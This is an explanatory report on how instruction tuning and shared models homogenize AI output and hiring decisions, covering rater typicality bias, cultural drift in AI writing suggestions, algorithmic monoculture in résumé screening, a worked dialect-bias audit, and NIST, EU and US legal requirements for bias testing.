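### Why raters' preferences reduce variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers during instruction tuning. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will favour typical answers over unusual ones of equal quality. The researchers express this as

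r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The base model, before instruction tuning, gives the answer the probability π_ref(y | x), which is used to measure how typical the answer is. The number α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and ε is noise.

The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating but could differ in overall helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters preferred the more typical answer. Some of this preference may be justified, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

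During tuning, developers reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalize it for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible model under these rules gives answers the probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the likely answers more likely. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3. Cubing the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%.

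If the third joke is the only one in a regional dialect, its share falls from 20% to 5%, although the raters would find it just as useful. A preference for typical text could therefore disadvantage any group whose way of writing is rare in the pretraining data, even if no rater dislikes the group. Zhang and colleagues did not test this for dialects, but it would fit Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models steer answers towards Standard American English.

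More ratings would not solve the problem if most raters share the preference. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several changes to training that might solve it. One method keeps good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and another explicitly rewards novelty and surprise.

### Prompts that restore variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while the most typical answer to a request for five with probabilities is a varied set.

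They tested this on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The diversity score in the table is 100 × (1 − average similarity), so a higher score means more variety.

| | One answer at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list. For jokes, a list without probabilities achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all possible answers, and sometimes worse. The probabilities may matter more for stories. When people rated how different pairs of stories were on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

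Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became more varied by most measures. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But more answers had no identifiable main idea, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Some of the added variety may therefore be in the wording rather than the ideas.

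Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also address the problem in training, because users should not have to know such techniques. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can add the wording to its product where users won't see it. This would take little effort, but Google's experience with Gemini's historical pictures suggests that hidden instructions can add variety where it does not belong. Variety would also be unwelcome when a user needs the standard wording of a legal notice.

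### AI suggestions for Indian and American writers

Models can also make people's own writing more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote unaided, while others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

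The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when the writers had used AI. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above the 55% it would have reached by labeling every writer Indian. Since the emails contained little about food or festivals, the suggestions seem to have affected style as well as subject matter.

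The number of errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so correcting non-native speakers' grammar is unlikely to explain the effect. The researchers also compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. AI moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12).

The direction of the drift fits the model's suggestions. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. The first celebrity it suggested to Indian participants was never the one they ended up writing about. One participant who wrote about the Hindu festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another, who used AI, wrote of "joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

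The model could cause this drift without inferring that a writer was Indian. In a preliminary test, it made Western suggestions by default and Indian ones once the text provided an Indian context. Writers from the culture the model defaults to get useful suggestions from the first word, while others have to type more before the suggestions fit.

With AI, the average time per text fell by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. But Indians took more of their text from the model (53%, compared with 42% for Americans) and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

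The study is small, and the texts could be as short as 50 words. The statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so the results are less certain than they appear. The drop in the classifier's accuracy also supports the conclusion, but it comes from the same texts.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Each writer then has a good reason to accept the help, because the loss of variety affects readers as a whole and is barely noticeable in any one story.

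### Groups whose members all seem alike

A model may describe one group with less variety than another. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this homogeneity bias. It reports that Lee and colleagues (2024) found more uniform descriptions of socially subordinate groups than of dominant ones, especially between racial groups. In another study the survey cites, GPT-4's stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu, and its descriptions of Latina women often used "passionate" and "vibrant".

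None of these words is an insult, so a search for negative language would not find the problem. A reader might not notice it in a single story either, since a Chinese character can plausibly practise kung fu. The bias becomes visible only across many stories, when characters from one group repeatedly lead the same life while those from another lead varied ones.

Some researchers and companies want to save money by asking a model to answer survey questions as, for example, a Black woman would. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) examined this practice by comparing four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers were less varied than people's for every group and every type of question. Raising the randomness setting did not solve this, because the answers became incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as human ones.

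The study also compared the models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders'. A survey that relied on such answers could measure what other people think a group believes.

Models tended to give more realistic answers for Black men and women when prompted with names that suggest race than with explicit labels, so a proxy can be more useful than the label it replaces. Names may work better because people seldom state their race when they write about their own lives, so texts that contain the label are more often written about a group than by its members. But names do not reliably indicate identity, and the answers were still less varied than human ones.

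Some groups hardly appear when the user does not mention them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) calls this erasure and distinguishes it from stereotyping, where a group appears in a distorted form. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an example from the University of Washington, in which six models continued the beginning of a story about a talking animal 23,800 times. Of the characters, 41% were male, 2% were female, and the rest had no stated gender or a neutral one.

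The models chose male characters between 12% of the time (Olmo 3) and 65% of the time (GPT-5.1). But no model chose female characters more than 4% of the time, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A parent who switched between these models would therefore get different stories but still almost no female animals.

People who continued the same kind of story were also more likely to make each animal male. The researchers suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid gender bias. If so, this correction reduced the number of male characters without adding female ones.

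### When many employers use the same model

Similar decisions can harm people more directly than similar stories can. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compare this to a farm region that grows a single crop. One possible result is outcome homogenization, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define as the extent to which particular people or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

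Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same person is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If all ten use one model with the same criteria, the figure is 50%, even though each employer rejects the same number of people in both cases.

Partial agreement can also have a large effect. Suppose half of the applicants have an 80% chance of rejection at each employer, and the other half have a 20% chance. The average is still 50%, but the share of people whom all ten employers reject is now

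½ × 0.8¹⁰ + ½ × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 5.4%.

This is more than 50 times the figure for independent decisions with equal chances. Much of the increase may be reasonable if the first half really are less qualified, but not if they differ only in dialect or age.

A hypothetical labour market shows what happens when models share a bias against a proxy. It has ten groups of equal size, each with one cue, such as a dialect or a type of first name. Every employer automatically rejects everyone with one particular cue and rejects half of all other applicants at random.

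Suppose ten employers use models to screen applicants from ten equal-sized groups, each associated with a different cue. If each model penalizes a different cue, every applicant is certain to be rejected by one employer and has a 50% chance with each of the other nine. About 0.2% of each group would be rejected by all ten. If all ten models penalize the same cue, every employer rejects everyone in that group, while only 0.1% of applicants in the other groups receive ten rejections. In both cases, an audit of any single employer would show that it rejects one entire group and 55% of applicants overall. An auditor would have to compare employers to learn whether they all reject the same group.

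### How often models make the same mistakes

Employers use different models, whose mistakes may differ. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

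Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and an accurate model that errs will tend to choose one that is nearly right. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline, like the unrelated answers in the study of metaphors.

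The same researchers had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the 20 employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. All the employers in a simulated market had the same job description, so some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable for that job.

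Shared training data is one likely cause of such agreement. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* found that decision-makers who shared training data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. When they adapted the same large pretrained model, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it.

### Four million real applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, a classifier compared the applicants' play with that of current employees and recommended some of the applicants. The study shows what can happen when many employers depend on one supplier, although the classifiers were not generative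 models.

The classifiers recommended no position to 10% of people who applied to four and 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent, with each application facing the average rejection rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

People who apply ten times may be weaker candidates than those who find a job on the first attempt. To address this, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a sample of applicants, including models for jobs those applicants had never applied to. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in simulated applications to related jobs, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

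Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the earlier experiment, in which fictitious applications went to 108 large companies. Total rejections in that experiment were about as common as independent decisions would predict, so they suggest that the excess in their own data may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious résumés were designed to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and human employers might also agree about the weakest ones.

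The study also found racial gaps, although the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants was significantly lower than the rate for the most successful group, and less than four fifths of it. Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications to these positions. Features of the games apparently acted as proxies for race in some models, which could not be seen in the overall averages.

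### A shared bias against older applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether language models share biases based on proxies. They gave ten open-weight models a job vacancy and two candidates in 760 experiments covering 76 occupations. In each experiment, they varied one candidate's name to suggest race and gender, and the year of graduation to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. They ran every test on both the base and finished versions of each model.

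A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The table shows the actual rates.

| | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

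Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications. The finished models' choices depended more on how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the job, so the models more often agreed on which candidate was weaker. Agreement in demographic bias also grew, but by much less.

Age explained most of the difference between groups, and names explained less. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. In eight of the ten models, training after pretraining shifted decisions against older candidates. Olmo's intermediate versions are public, and the researchers used them to trace its shift to the stage in which the model learns from example responses. That stage also improved its judgment of qualifications the most.

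Bone and colleagues conclude that this training made inequality worse. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between those rates fell from almost three to less than two. Which measure matters more is debatable, but the larger gap in points means that more people are excluded because of their group.

A graduation year can also suggest things other than age. If two candidates have the same work history but one graduated 20 years earlier, a model might infer that the earlier graduate had long gaps in employment. Rejecting older applicants for that reason would still put them at a disadvantage, and if an applicant tried ten employers with different models, nearly all of the models could make the same inference.

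For race, by contrast, the models tended to favour Black candidates slightly, as in most of the newer résumé tests, but the size and direction of the change during training varied. Developers may have paid less attention to age than to race, which would explain why a bias against older people could develop in so many models at once. The study did not test this explanation.

### Arguments for uniform decisions

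Uniform decisions have some advantages. If every employer uses the same criteria, an applicant's success depends less on which recruiter reads the application and how many applications the person has time to send. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When employers ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all employers used the same language model, the ratio was only about two.

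When employers shared a single model, successful applicants also got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. The number of jobs was fixed, so agreement between employers changed who found work without increasing unemployment. This is a reason not to read the figures for missed interviews as forecasts of unemployment. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical model of a hiring market, that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

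Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that employers who share an algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method. When one employer overlooks a good candidate, another with an independent method may still notice them, but a shared algorithm repeats the mistake. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a single shared model matched the best candidates with jobs less often than a mixture of models did. However, the most accurate recent models gave employers the best results, even though they were more alike than randomly selected models.

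Overall welfare is an average, but the harm falls on particular people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses a man who learns that every firm he applied to used the same algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition. The paper examines the argument that people in his position could reasonably reject such a system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to someone else.

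When there are more applicants than jobs, accepting one applicant means rejecting another. It still matters whether the same people are rejected every time, and why. It is good for employers to apply the same criterion when it is relevant to the job, but if they all judge by dialect or graduation year, an applicant rejected by one employer loses the chance of being judged fairly by another.

In Kim and colleagues' simulations, using several models instead of one lowers exclusion considerably, though far less than independent decisions would. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies create their own instruction-tuning data instead of all using the same public datasets. They did not test whether this would make the models' biases less alike, and companies that hire similar raters might still end up with similar preferences.

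## What the NIST profile and the law ask developers to check

Developers are better placed than any single employer to find biases that many hiring systems share, because they can examine the training data and test a model before anyone uses it. In the United States, NIST suggests ways to do this but cannot require them. From December 2027, the European Union will require similar checks for hiring software and other high-risk systems.

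### What NIST suggests measuring

In the generative AI profile, NIST's suggested action MS-2.11-004 lists eight sources of bias in training and test data: differences in outcomes between groups, incomplete or unbalanced sources, poor coverage of some groups, hidden bias in text, images or audio, proxies for demographic groups, the digital divide, filtering, and AI-generated data. The next action, MS-2.11-005, adds a check on the share of synthetic data. Neither action sets limits or prescribes a particular test.

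Developers can't check outcomes, balance and coverage without knowing which groups the data represents. Software can estimate this for people in pictures, though less reliably for race than for gender. Web text seldom allows a comparable estimate. Hidden bias is easier to measure, for example by counting how often pictures of each group have captions with crime words.

A developer needs to find out how well a proxy, such as image metadata or dialect, predicts group membership and whether it changes the model's output. The developer could train a classifier to predict the group from camera settings, but few photo collections record both the settings and the group. This check is still needed if the metadata is deleted, because image encoders can recover some of the settings from the pixels. For dialect, matched-pair tests already show whether the output changes.

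A simple measure of the digital divide is a language's share of the training text divided by its share of the intended users. A ratio of 0.1 means that the language has a tenth of the text its share of users would suggest. This works for languages that language detectors recognize well, but there is no similarly easy method for income, age or sex. NIST rightly includes test data in this item, because popular image tests based on Western pictures have favoured models trained only on English captions.

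The item "Filtering of hate speech or content" is ambiguous. It could mean that developers should check whether their filters remove enough hate speech, or whether they remove too much content from some groups. The second reading seems more likely, because the item appears in a list of sources of bias. Developers can test for this by running the filter on a labelled sample and comparing removal rates between groups, as researchers did for the C4 blocklist. Native speakers would also need to read a sample, because dialect classifiers make many mistakes on web pages.

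Developers know how much synthetic data they generated themselves, but they have to estimate how much came in from the web. Suppose a detector flags a share f of all pages. It wrongly flags a share a of human pages and correctly flags a share c of AI pages. The estimated share of AI pages is then

(f − a) / (c − a).

If the detector flags 12% of pages, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the estimate is 12.4%. The method becomes unreliable when the detection rate is low. One detector had a detection rate of 15% for languages other than English. At that rate, if 3% of pages are flagged, the estimate is 14% with a false-alarm rate of 1% and 8% with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

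NIST also wants developers to check that training data is not "overly homogenous" and that they have removed duplicates, especially from synthetic data. Average similarity between texts is easy to calculate, but it can stay almost the same while a small group's writing disappears. Developers could also count rare features, such as the habitual "be" of African American English (AAE), before and after they add synthetic text.

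### A dialect audit from start to finish

A hypothetical company wants to check an assistant that reads applicants' short written answers and recommends whom to interview for warehouse jobs. The job requires no formal writing, so the auditors decide that dialect should not affect the recommendations. Before seeing any results, they also decide to accept a gap of at most two percentage points in recommendation rates between dialects, because it is easy to find excuses for a gap afterwards.

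They collect 1,000 answers in Standard American English (SAE). Speakers of AAE rewrite them, and other speakers check that each new version sounds natural and means the same. A third version keeps the standard grammar but adds typing errors, to measure any penalty that applies to unusual text in general.

The assistant then assesses each answer separately. It uses the employer's real prompt, company description and job requirements because some biases appear only when the prompt is realistic. The table shows the results for the two dialects.

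| | SAE version accepted | SAE version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AAE version accepted | 520 | 40 |
| AAE version rejected | 110 | 330 |

The assistant accepts 63% of the SAE answers and 56% of the AAE answers. Only the 150 pairs with different decisions contribute to this gap. If b and c are the two kinds of differing pairs and n is the number of all pairs, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(150 − 4.9) / 1,000 ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

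The gap is therefore 7 points (95% confidence interval about 4.6 to 9.4), clearly above the limit. The assistant accepts 60% of the answers with typing errors, so about three points of the gap may be a penalty for any non-standard text and four points a penalty for AAE in particular. Neither penalty is justified for this job. If the employer also uses the assistant to rank applicants, the auditors need to repeat the test with several answers at once.

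The simplest remedy may be to ask about experience and available shifts instead of requesting written answers, so that the assistant receives little or no dialect. If the employer needs written answers, the company can change the prompt or the model. It should then repeat the audit with new answers, since a correction that works on the first set may fail on others. NIST similarly suggests reassessing a model after fine-tuning.

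A company that rents a model can do all of this, but only the model's developer has the data to trace the bias to its source.

### A voluntary profile under revision

NIST developed the profile partly to fulfil an executive order of October 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By June 2026, the page no longer mentioned the order, but it still listed the profile and described the framework as voluntary.

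NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the updated online version, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction concerns the parent framework and does not name the generative AI profile, so it is unclear whether the profile's bias checks will remain. Checks on demographic groups are more likely to change than the measurement of the share of AI-generated data, which seems uncontroversial.

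Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but left legal definitions unchanged for now. The next day, NIST updated its topic page on AI, first published in 2017. The page is now called *Super intelligence* and still lists the framework.

### Data and bias in the EU AI Act

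Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications. Their providers, the companies that develop them or have them developed, must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system.

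Article 10 does not mention proxies, but a provider could well have to check whether a dialect lowers applicants' scores. The requirement to consider where a system will be used is also relevant to the digital divide. For example, a hiring system trained mostly on American text might not meet that requirement in Portugal.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. For uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

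The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law generally prohibits using "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It came into force in July 2026, so companies can rely on it before the duties themselves apply.

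The permission has six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
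- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect applicants, but they also limit what an audit can find. The ban on sharing makes it difficult for employers to pool their records and learn whether they all reject the same people. Deleting the data makes it harder to check later whether a bias has returned. For dialect, the first condition favours matched pairs, since auditors can write the test answers themselves without information about real applicants.

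Article 4a does not require developers to test systems that are not high-risk. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may therefore be allowed, but not required, to look for dialect bias under this article. The National Law Review reports that in a January 2026 joint opinion on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

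### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when an apparently neutral practice excludes one group more than others and the employer either cannot show that the practice is job-related and necessary or refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that works as well. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991.

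Proxies mostly fall under disparate impact because usually no one chose them to exclude a group. If an employer deliberately screened out AAE to avoid hiring Black applicants, that would be disparate treatment. A model that changes its decision when only the name changes is harder to classify, because its output depends on a racial cue but no person may have intended this.

Disparate impact compares protected groups, and speakers of a dialect are not a protected group in themselves. In the warehouse example, suppose that 30% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants write in AAE, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. The acceptance rates are

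Black applicants: 63% − 0.30 × 7 = 60.9%
white applicants: 63% − 0.02 × 7 = 62.9%.

Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate suggests disparate impact. In this example the ratio is 0.97. The dialect gap would have to exceed 44 points before the ratio fell below 0.8, because most of the Black applicants write in SAE and the assistant treats them like everyone else. An audit that compares only racial averages could therefore miss a serious bias against people who write in AAE. Statistical significance is another test, and with enough applicants a two-point gap could meet it.

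### Federal policy since April 2025

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, long used disparate impact to challenge screening tests and hiring technology, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program explains.

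In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The law firm Ogletree lists similar 2026 rules from the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor. These changes have limited direct effect on hiring because Title VI covers employment only in some circumstances, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* points out.

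A June 2026 Justice Department opinion on Title VII is more important for hiring. According to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), the opinion concludes that liability based on unequal effects alone is unconstitutional, although such effects may be evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion also concludes that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unlawful.

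The opinion does not bind the courts or repeal the law Congress passed in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they can expect little help from the federal government if they were rejected because of an unintended proxy. They may also find it hard to discover the proxy themselves, since they see only their own rejection.

### State laws and the Workday case

Some states and cities have their own rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Illinois passed a law in 2024 that forbids employers who use AI from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

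New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they could miss a dialect gap like the one in the warehouse example. They also leave out age, the characteristic on which recent language models' biases were most similar.

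Age is central to a well-known lawsuit over AI hiring software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). If this is true, many employers rejected the same person because they used the same supplier.

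Workday has argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply, which the judge called "odd" for a company based in California, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The case is going ahead, but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

In November 2026, Workday asked the court to split the joint age claims of about 15,000 people into individual lawsuits. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The decision could affect other claims about proxies, because a pattern that is obvious in thousands of applications may be impossible to prove from one person's rejections.

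### Testing without demographic data

To find out whether a proxy harms a group, a company usually needs to know who belongs to the group. Many companies do not have this information, and the law may bar some from collecting it. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that many privacy laws make exceptions for bias testing, but not all do. Collecting the data can also do harm, because companies may misidentify people, expand surveillance of groups that already face discrimination, or use the data for other purposes.

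*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes ten ways to measure disparities. Five of them concern real people, and the table applies those five to the hiring assistant.

| Method | How it could work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Applicants fill in a voluntary form that recruiters cannot see | Those who answer may differ from those who decline |
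| Observe or infer | Software estimates race from names and addresses | It gets some people wrong |
| Use surrogates | The company compares postcodes without labelling individuals | Postcodes only partly reflect race |
| Add other datasets | The company links its records to existing demographic data | Linking records creates privacy risks |
| Search for affected groups | An algorithm looks for clusters of applicants with low acceptance rates | It may be unclear what the people in a cluster share |

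The third method uses proxies to find bias, and it tends to make the bias look smaller than it is. Suppose that 70% of applicants from one set of postcodes are Black, compared with 10% from another. If the assistant's acceptance rates differ by ten points between Black and other applicants, and postcode itself has no effect, the two sets of postcodes will differ by only

(0.70 − 0.10) × 10 = 6 points.

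A company could recover the original gap by dividing the six points by 0.6, unless the assistant also responded to the postcode itself, for example by penalizing long commutes.

Two other methods examine how a system treats words, names or pictures that represent groups. The dialect audit is an example, and it avoids most of the dilemma because it needs no data about applicants. But it cannot show how many applicants the bias affects, because that depends on how many of them write in the dialect. The remaining three methods are using synthetic data, reviewing a system's design for likely problems, and talking with the people the system affects.

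Bogen also describes ways to protect the data, such as giving it to a separate team or deleting it early. Employers might be able to check whether several of them reject the same group by using secure multi-party computation, which lets organizations calculate joint statistics without showing each other their records. It is less certain whether this would satisfy the EU's ban on access by other parties.

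In its guidelines, the Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit, puts more weight on the people who supply the data. It calls for informed and continuing consent, the right of people to identify themselves, and a say for affected communities in what counts as fair. This would probably make the data more accurate and more acceptable to those communities, but it would be difficult for web text, whose authors are often unknown. Bogen argues that companies should not use missing data as an excuse to skip testing or to collect data carelessly. This seems right for dialect, since a company can start with matched pairs and collect personal data only if it needs to know how many people are affected.

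### Objections to the checks

Critics of disparate impact, including the Justice Department in its opinion, argue that it pushes employers to take race into account. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results may try to even them out, which could mean treating individuals differently because of their race. BizPac Review's *Trump moves against controversial disparate impact standard setting off outrage* (2026) quotes the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, thanking the department for helping to restore "our colorblind Constitution". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

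The hiring tests give the critics some support, because several models favoured Black candidates and women despite instructions against it. A developer who looks only at average results for groups could introduce this kind of bias while trying to remove another. But the finding is also a reason to test, because nobody would have noticed the bias without matched pairs.

The objection applies much less to the dialect audit. Its standard is that an answer should get the same result from the assistant whichever dialect the applicant uses. Someone who rejects disparate impact could accept that standard, because it requires no racial balancing. The remedy of replacing written answers with questions about experience doesn't use race either.

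An audit still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which differences should not count. The auditors decided that dialect was irrelevant to warehouse work, but an employer hiring editors might reasonably decide otherwise. Bogen accepts that all technology involves such choices and warns against the idea that "debiasing" can make a system neutral. An untested assistant also applies a standard, even though nobody chose it.

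The objection about cost is stronger. The European Union says its delay is partly due to technical standards and national oversight bodies arriving late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A dialect audit costs a small software company about as much as a large one, and most of the money probably goes to people who write and check the answers. Developers could reduce this cost by sharing test sets, although models might then learn to pass the published tests. Each employer would still need to run the test with its own prompt.
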